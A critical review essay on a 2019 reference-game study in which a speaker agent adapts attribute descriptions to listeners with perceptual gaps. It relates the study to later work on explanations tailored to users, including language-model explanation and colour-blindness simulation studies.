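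One cause of the drop is that the speaker and listener can score the same images differently, and the listener chooses by its own scores. Suppose the speaker's ALE scores give the target a lead of 0.3 on "striped", while the listener's PNAS scores give the confounder a lead of 0.2. A listener who understands stripes well will then choose the confounder every time, even though "striped" was a good choice by the speaker's scores.

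Training should remove part of the problem, because the speaker learns $V$ from its rewards with PNAS listeners. It can discover that some attributes are unreliable with all of them and prefer others, so a score above chance doesn't prove that the speaker adapts to individuals. A speaker without an embedding would have been the right comparison here too, but Corona, Alaniz and Akata used only the random one. The improvement across the sequence on AwA2 is better evidence of adaptation, for the reason given above.

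Corona and colleagues present the experiment as a step towards handling the difference between human eyes and digital cameras. It is a small step because both modules are convolutional networks trained first on the same photographs and then on the same attribute labels. People probably differ from either network more than the two networks differ from each other. If so, the sharp fall suggests that the method may work poorly with people. Corona and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that their approach is not sufficient when perception differs fundamentally.

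### New listeners, but no new kinds

The paper describes its speaker as adapting quickly to novel agents. These new listeners come from clusters the speaker met in training, so the experiments are a fair test of whether it can recognise which kind of listener it has met. They don't show how it would handle a kind of listener that was missing from training.

The connections between attributes that help the speaker adapt quickly could then mislead it. If all the colour-blind listeners in training had trouble with every colour, the speaker could misjudge a new listener who confuses red and green but sees yellow well. After this listener guesses wrong on "red beak", the speaker may stop using "yellow feet" too. It will then earn less reward than it could, and it may be slow to discover the mistake because it no longer mentions yellow. The random choices of the epsilon-greedy policy would eventually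 correct this, but only in practice games.

Corona, Alaniz and Akata could have tested this by training on 20 clusters and holding out five for evaluation. A speaker that mostly recognises known types should do much worse on those five, while one that can also learn a listener's gaps one by one should start slowly and catch up. This matters for explanation systems because nobody has a complete list of the ways users differ. Telling K-means how many groups to look for also made the clustering test easier.

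### What the reviewers asked for

All three reviewers voted to accept Corona and colleagues' paper, and according to the meta-review, the authors' reply had generally addressed the reviewers' concerns. The published version includes several details that Reviewer 2 had asked about, such as what the error bands show and what "without agent embeddings" means.

Reviewer 3 made one request that remained open, for a comparison with a policy that maximises its reward over the practice games. The reviewer found it odd that the active policy's reward depends on the accuracy of $V$, and argued that simply rewarding the speaker for winning should also produce an informative embedding if communication is perfect. Reviewer 2 supported the request and wrote after the rebuttal that, without an answer, the role of the practice and evaluation stages was still hard to understand.

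According to Reviewer 3, the authors replied that the epsilon-greedy policy led to more informative embeddings than the active policy, although the two performed similarly in the game. The reviewer called this "orthogonal to the question" but still raised the paper's score to 7.

The published paper claims instead that optimising for reward yields "similarly informative embeddings". The change matters because the active policy is meant to produce informative embeddings. If the reviewer's account of the rebuttal is right, the authors then thought a simpler method did this better. In the published version the two methods are equal, which is still no reason to prefer the more complicated one. The paper supports the new wording by pointing out that the two policies perform almost identically in the game, but this is weak evidence, since the rebuttal apparently described equal performance with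 unequal embeddings.

The epsilon-greedy results partly answer Reviewer 3. In most practice games, that speaker names whatever it expects to win with, and its later performance is not measurably worse. A policy rewarded only for practice games might well perform about as well. But the epsilon-greedy speaker also makes random choices and has no separate practice network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. A clean experiment would keep $\pi_S$ and change only the reward, replacing $R$ with the sum of the practice rewards.

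Reviewer 2 also suggested testing the speaker with people, since the simulated listeners stand in for human users, but said this could be left to future work. The published paper has no human listeners, though later studies did test adaptive speakers with people. Twenty practice games would be easy to arrange in a laboratory, but they are a lot to ask of someone who just wants an explanation. A person might also learn what "rufous" means while playing, whereas a simulated listener's understanding doesn't change between games.

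## Explanations fitted to the listener in Akata's work and in later studies

Corona and colleagues end their paper by suggesting that explainable AI could use the speaker's embeddings to find groups of listeners with similar gaps in understanding, and fit explanations to each group. Users should find these explanations easier to understand. A program that has identified a cardinal could mention the red plumage to most people and the pointed crest to people who have trouble distinguishing colours. Developers can write and check 25 versions of an explanation, but not a separate one for every user. However, someone who fits no group well gets an explanation meant for other people.

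The proposal also raises a problem that the game doesn't, because an explanation should give the real reason for a decision. In the game, any attribute that separates the two pictures is a good message, so the speaker can avoid colour without misleading anyone. But suppose the program recognised the cardinal by the colour of its plumage. A colour-blind user could easily check an explanation based on the crest, but it would give the wrong reason for the decision.

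### The user's perspective

Authaler (2021), in *Towards AI systems that can explain decisions*, a portrait of Akata for the University of Tübingen's machine-learning cluster, quotes her as saying that "thinking about explainability from the user's perspective is really necessary". Akata distinguishes two kinds of explanation. Introspection shows what happens inside the system, for instance with a map of the image regions that most influenced its answer. Justification gives reasons in terms that people use. In her example, a system calls a bird a cardinal because it has a red body, a red beak and a black face. All three features depend on colour, so this justification would be of little use to the colour-blind listener in the 2019 game.

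Around 2015, as a postdoctoral researcher in Saarbrücken, Akata was using attributes like those in the game to improve image classification when she realised that they could also serve as explanations. She then worked on explanations in natural language with Trevor Darrell's group at Berkeley. Authaler's portrait mostly describes users in general, who want to question a system and see why it fails, and doesn't discuss how they differ from one another.

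The idea of fitting explanations to the listener appears in *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet and colleagues, 2020), a plan for systems that work with people instead of replacing them. Its 26 authors are listed alphabetically, so Akata's name coming first doesn't mean the agenda is her personal view. The agenda describes everyday explanations as contrastive, selective and social. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, and they expect one or two causes, not the whole chain. Explainers fit their answers to what they think the listener believes.

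The reference game has a small version of all three features. The attribute has to separate the target from one particular confounder, the speaker can name only one attribute, and it chooses according to what it has learned about the listener. The agenda also includes the open question of how to personalise explanations to users' "needs and capabilities". One of its imagined applications is a robot dog that explains medical terms to a teenage leukaemia patient and remembers which ones it has explained before. Such a system would have to keep track of a listener whose understanding grows, whereas the listeners' understanding in the 2019 game does not.

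### Where the paper sits in DEXIM

The 2019 paper's European Research Council funding came from Akata's project DEXIM (Deeply Explainable Intelligent Machines). According to *Making robots explain their actions*, the project's entry in the EU research database CORDIS, explanations are valuable partly because they help users adapt to upcoming situations. In the reference game, the machine adapts instead of the user.

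CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, a progress report for the second half of 2023, sets out three research questions: how to build systems that explain their decisions in natural language, how to do this with less supervision, and how several agents can work together while communicating in a way that people can interpret. The 2019 paper appears under the third question, while the project's work on generating explanations, such as a method for visual attention and a benchmark for written explanations, appears under the first.

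This is a sensible place for the paper, because its speaker describes pictures and doesn't explain decisions. The report's wording fits less well, because it refers to "emergent communication protocols" and a noisy channel of limited bandwidth, while the 2019 game has a fixed vocabulary and every message arrives intact. Only the limited bandwidth matches, since the speaker can send only one attribute per game. The report lists two other systems under the same question, and both deal with readable messages differently.

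### A classifier that asks questions

*Explainable Observer-Classifier for Explainable Binary Decisions* (Alaniz and Akata, 2019) divides image recognition between two networks. The classifier has no access to the image and must identify it by querying the observer about one attribute at a time, such as whether the animal has whiskers. The observer receives the image and answers yes or no. The possible queries and answers form a decision tree. Alaniz and Akata count the tree as introspection, because it shows the steps that led to the classification, and the attribute names as justification, because they give each step a meaning people can understand.

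A revised version appeared at CVPR as Alaniz, Marcos and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Decision Trees Recurrently Through Communication*. An LSTM keeps track of the classifier's place in the tree, and a separate memory lists every answer so far. Training reduces the following loss over $T$ questions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[(1-\lambda)\,\text{CE}(y,\hat y^{(t)}) + \lambda\,\text{CE}(\alpha_{y,c^{(t)}},\hat a_{c^{(t)}})\right]$$

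CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. The first term compares the classifier's current guess $\hat y^{(t)}$ with the true class $y$. This term is counted after every question, which rewards the classifier for asking useful questions early. The second term compares the observer's answer $\hat a$ about the chosen attribute $c^{(t)}$ with the human label $\alpha$ for that class. If $\lambda$ is zero, the networks learn their own attributes, which may not mean anything to a person. The version with named attributes used $\lambda = 0.2$.

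Breaking the decision into a series of questions reduced accuracy only slightly. On the CUB bird photographs, the version with named attributes classified 77.9% of images correctly, compared with 79.0% for an ordinary image network without explanations and 70.6% for a classical decision tree built on predicted attributes. The new system typically used only 38 of the 312 attributes. On ImageNet, which has no attribute labels, the version with invented attributes reached 72.8%, compared with 73.0% for the ordinary network.

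The tree also shows where a decision went wrong. In one photograph of a flying green kingfisher, the black wings weren't visible, so the observer answered "no" to "black wings" and the classifier misclassified the bird as a belted kingfisher. The 2019 speaker's value function offers no similar way to trace a conclusion back to the evidence.

The two systems are otherwise fairly similar, in that each has an agent that chooses attributes one by one and stores the results in an LSTM. The 2019 speaker uses these results to learn what its listener understands, while the classifier uses them to identify what is in the picture. The classifier and observer also train together, with error signals passing between them, so neither has to infer what an unfamiliar partner doesn't understand from that partner's behaviour. Alaniz and colleagues cite the 2019 game as work on effective communication when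 agents misunderstand concepts, but their own agents don't face such misunderstandings.

Their user study ran into the problem because some attributes, such as "cone beak", are hard to recognise. The researchers gave all participants icons and a sketch of bird anatomy. This is a simple alternative to modelling each listener, and it may often be the better one when the listener only lacks a word. Participants saw a bird photograph with two sets of three attributes, each from a different model, and chose the set that fitted better. They preferred the new system's attributes in 48% of comparisons with an attribute-based network that had no tree, and the network's in 17%. Against the classical tree, the result was nearly even, at 29% to 26.5%. The study did not test whether participants understood the classifier's decision.

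Combining the two systems could address the problem of the cardinal's crest. If the classifier asked only about attributes that a particular user understands, that user could understand its explanation, and the explanation would still be the true reason for the decision. The classifier would probably lose some accuracy, especially for a user who can't use colour, but neither paper tests how much.

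### Drawings on a budget

The other companion system takes its idea from Pictionary, where one player draws an object and the others guess what it is. In *Abstracting Sketches through Simple Primitives*, Alaniz, Mancini and colleagues (2022) trained a network to redraw people's sketches with seven shapes: an arc, a circle, a line, a corner, a triangle, a square and a U-shape. For each pen stroke $s$, the network picks the most similar shape $p$, then turns and stretches it to fit.

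Nobody tells the network which shape is right. It learns by comparing a rendering of the stroke with a rendering of each transformed shape:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{p} \phi(s,p)\,\mathcal{L}_d(s, pT_s^p)$$

$\mathcal{L}_d$ measures the visual difference, $T_s^p$ is the transformation and $\phi$ scores how compatible the shape and stroke are. Stretching cannot turn a straight line into a circle, so a low $\phi$ keeps such incompatible pairs from dominating training.

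To test how much the drawings convey, the researchers limited the number of messages. One message was either three points from an original stroke or one complete shape, since both take six numbers and a label. They gave the reduced drawings to a classifier trained on ordinary human sketches of nine kinds of object. With a budget of 10%, it recognised 67.08% of the drawings made from the seven shapes, 51.21% of those made by an older method that uses only lines and arcs, and 26.88% of those made by the best method that selects pieces of the original strokes.

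The advantage disappears when there is room for the whole sketch. The classifier recognised 97.20% of complete human sketches but only 91.78% of the complete redrawn ones. Some strokes don't match any of the shapes. People often draw the main part of a shoe as a closed L, for example, and the network tends to turn it into a triangle.

Like the 2019 speaker, this system has a fixed, readable vocabulary and must convey a lot of information with little. But it draws the same picture for everyone, and the guesser is a classifier that never changes. Of the three papers under DEXIM's third question, only the 2019 one has partners who differ in what they understand.

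### Full sentences for a listener with gaps

Later researchers took up the problem of the less knowledgeable listener. *Speaking the Language of Your Listener* (2023) cites the 2019 game as one of its predecessors and describes that game's listener as having "an impaired perceptual system". The newer speaker produces whole sentences, and its listener must find the target among six photographs. The photographs come from five domains (appliances, food, indoor scenes, outdoor scenes and vehicles), and each listener was trained on only one. Given descriptions written by people, the listeners picked the right photograph 83% of the time in their own domain and 19% of the time in the others, where guessing would give 17%.

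Before it speaks, the speaker runs its planned sentence through a simulator, a network trained to predict what this type of listener will choose. If the simulator predicts a wrong choice, the speaker changes the internal state from which it generates the sentence and tries again. The researchers compared three speakers:

| Speaker | Listener's accuracy in its own domain | In other domains |
|---|---|---|
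| No simulator | 52.30% | 19.06% |
| Simulator of a listener who knows all five domains | 65.09% | 19.11% |
| Simulator of the actual type of listener | 71.77% | 26.74% |

The middle row separates the benefit of clarity from the benefit of adapting to the listener. Checking a sentence against a well-informed listener makes it clearer, but this helps only when the real listener already knows the subject. To help in an unfamiliar domain, a speaker has to model what the listener doesn't know, and even then nearly three quarters of the guesses were wrong.

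The speaker's sentences also became strange. For a listener limited to food, it described a picture of a pink food truck as "pink donuts", which a person might still understand. For a listener limited to indoor scenes, it described a salad with "must bookshelves in the salad?" The researchers acknowledge that such sentences could make sense to artificial listeners but not to people. Single attributes from a fixed list can't become garbled like this.

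This speaker is given the listener's type, whereas the 2019 speaker has to infer it. For future work, the researchers suggest letting the simulator learn during the interaction, which would reintroduce the part of the problem that Corona and colleagues studied.

### When the agents have different eyes

The 2019 speaker did much worse when it and its listeners used different image networks. In *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (2023), Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues found that agents with different image networks can still communicate. They took seven existing networks, which differed in design and in some cases in training data or method, and left them unchanged, adding only small layers for sending and receiving messages. The receiver had to find the target among 64 images. They don't mention the 2019 game in their review of related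 work.

Using different networks made little difference to how often pairs succeeded. When a message contained 16 numbers, pairs with different networks succeeded 95.3% of the time and pairs with the same network 99.3%. With 64 numbers, the rates were 99.2% and 98.6%. A new network could also learn an existing community's code faster than the enlarged community could develop one from scratch.

These agents had two advantages over Corona and colleagues' speaker, since both sides could learn and their messages were lists that could contain any numbers. Their success suggests that two image networks can have plenty in common even when they disagree about a label such as "striped". The messages don't help a person much, because nobody can read a list of 64 numbers. Mahaut and colleagues found some evidence that the agents' code captures high-level features of objects, but an explanation would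 still need words.

### Telling a language model who is listening

Current language models already have a large vocabulary and contain a lot of information about people, so one can try simply describing the listener in the prompt. Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ELI-Why* with questions such as "Why is the sky blue?" They prompted GPT-4 to write explanations for people with an elementary-school, high-school or graduate education. Human raters, who didn't know the intended level, then judged which level each explanation suited.

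The raters' majority judgement matched the intended level for only about half of GPT-4's explanations of 400 questions, compared with 79% of the explanations that the researchers had collected from suitable websites for 40 questions. Raters thought most of GPT-4's explanations suited high-school readers. An automatic analysis, which also covered three other model families, found that explanations for more educated readers were longer and used more complex words, but that the reading levels of explanations for different audiences often overlapped. In a second study, people judged how well explanations suited their own needs and found GPT-4's 20% less suitable on average than the collected ones.

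The GPT-4 version in these tests dates from June 2023, so the figures are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) reports more encouraging results for explanations of automated plans. Participants rated the adapted explanations as easier to understand than the initial ones. In a construction example, 49.8% of responses identified the user profile the system had written the explanation for, well above chance. Explanations for non-experts were harder to match to their profile than those for AI experts, which is a concern because non-experts probably need the adaptation most.

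Education is only a rough guide to what someone knows, and a label such as "colour-blind" can be an even poorer guide to what someone sees. In *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods*, Hayashi, Ozaki and colleagues (2025) gave the Ishihara test for colour blindness to vision-language models, which process both pictures and text. The models could state facts about colour blindness and describe the test, but they couldn't reproduce what colour-blind people see on the plates, and their answers resembled those of people with normal colour vision.

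*Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) tests newer models on a task that involves arranging 15 coloured caps by hue. Colour-blind people make characteristic mistakes that depend on their type of colour blindness. The researchers told each model which type to imitate and compared its arrangements with published results from 39 colour-blind viewers. They concluded that the models reproduced part of a textbook description, and more generally that written descriptions of people rarely make models answer as those people would.

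Textbook knowledge may be enough for a model to say "spotted belly" instead of "rufous belly". It is less useful when a colour-blind listener can see some colour differences but not others, because the speaker then has to predict how a particular pair of birds looks to that listener. The 2019 speaker can't make that prediction from a description either, but it gets evidence from each of the listener's guesses.

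In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, other researchers trained a speaker through interaction with another model. The trained speaker became more successful and more concise over repeated games with human listeners. During training, the researchers had to prevent the listener model from using the labels and descriptions of earlier rounds to find the answer without using the pictures. A simulated listener can reward messages for reasons that don't apply to people, as with the bookshelves in the salad.

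*Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) uses a more informative signal than whether the listener guessed correctly. The researchers trained a simulated listener to estimate where people look as they interpret a description, and turned these estimates into rewards for the speaker. They found that this was much better at teaching the speaker to be informative without being wordy than rewarding correct guesses alone. Gaze could show that a listener hesitated between two birds on hearing "rufous belly" and then happened to pick the right one. In the 2019 game, this would count only as a success. But the simulated gaze represents human listeners in general, so the speaker learns what usually helps people rather than what a particular person fails to understand.
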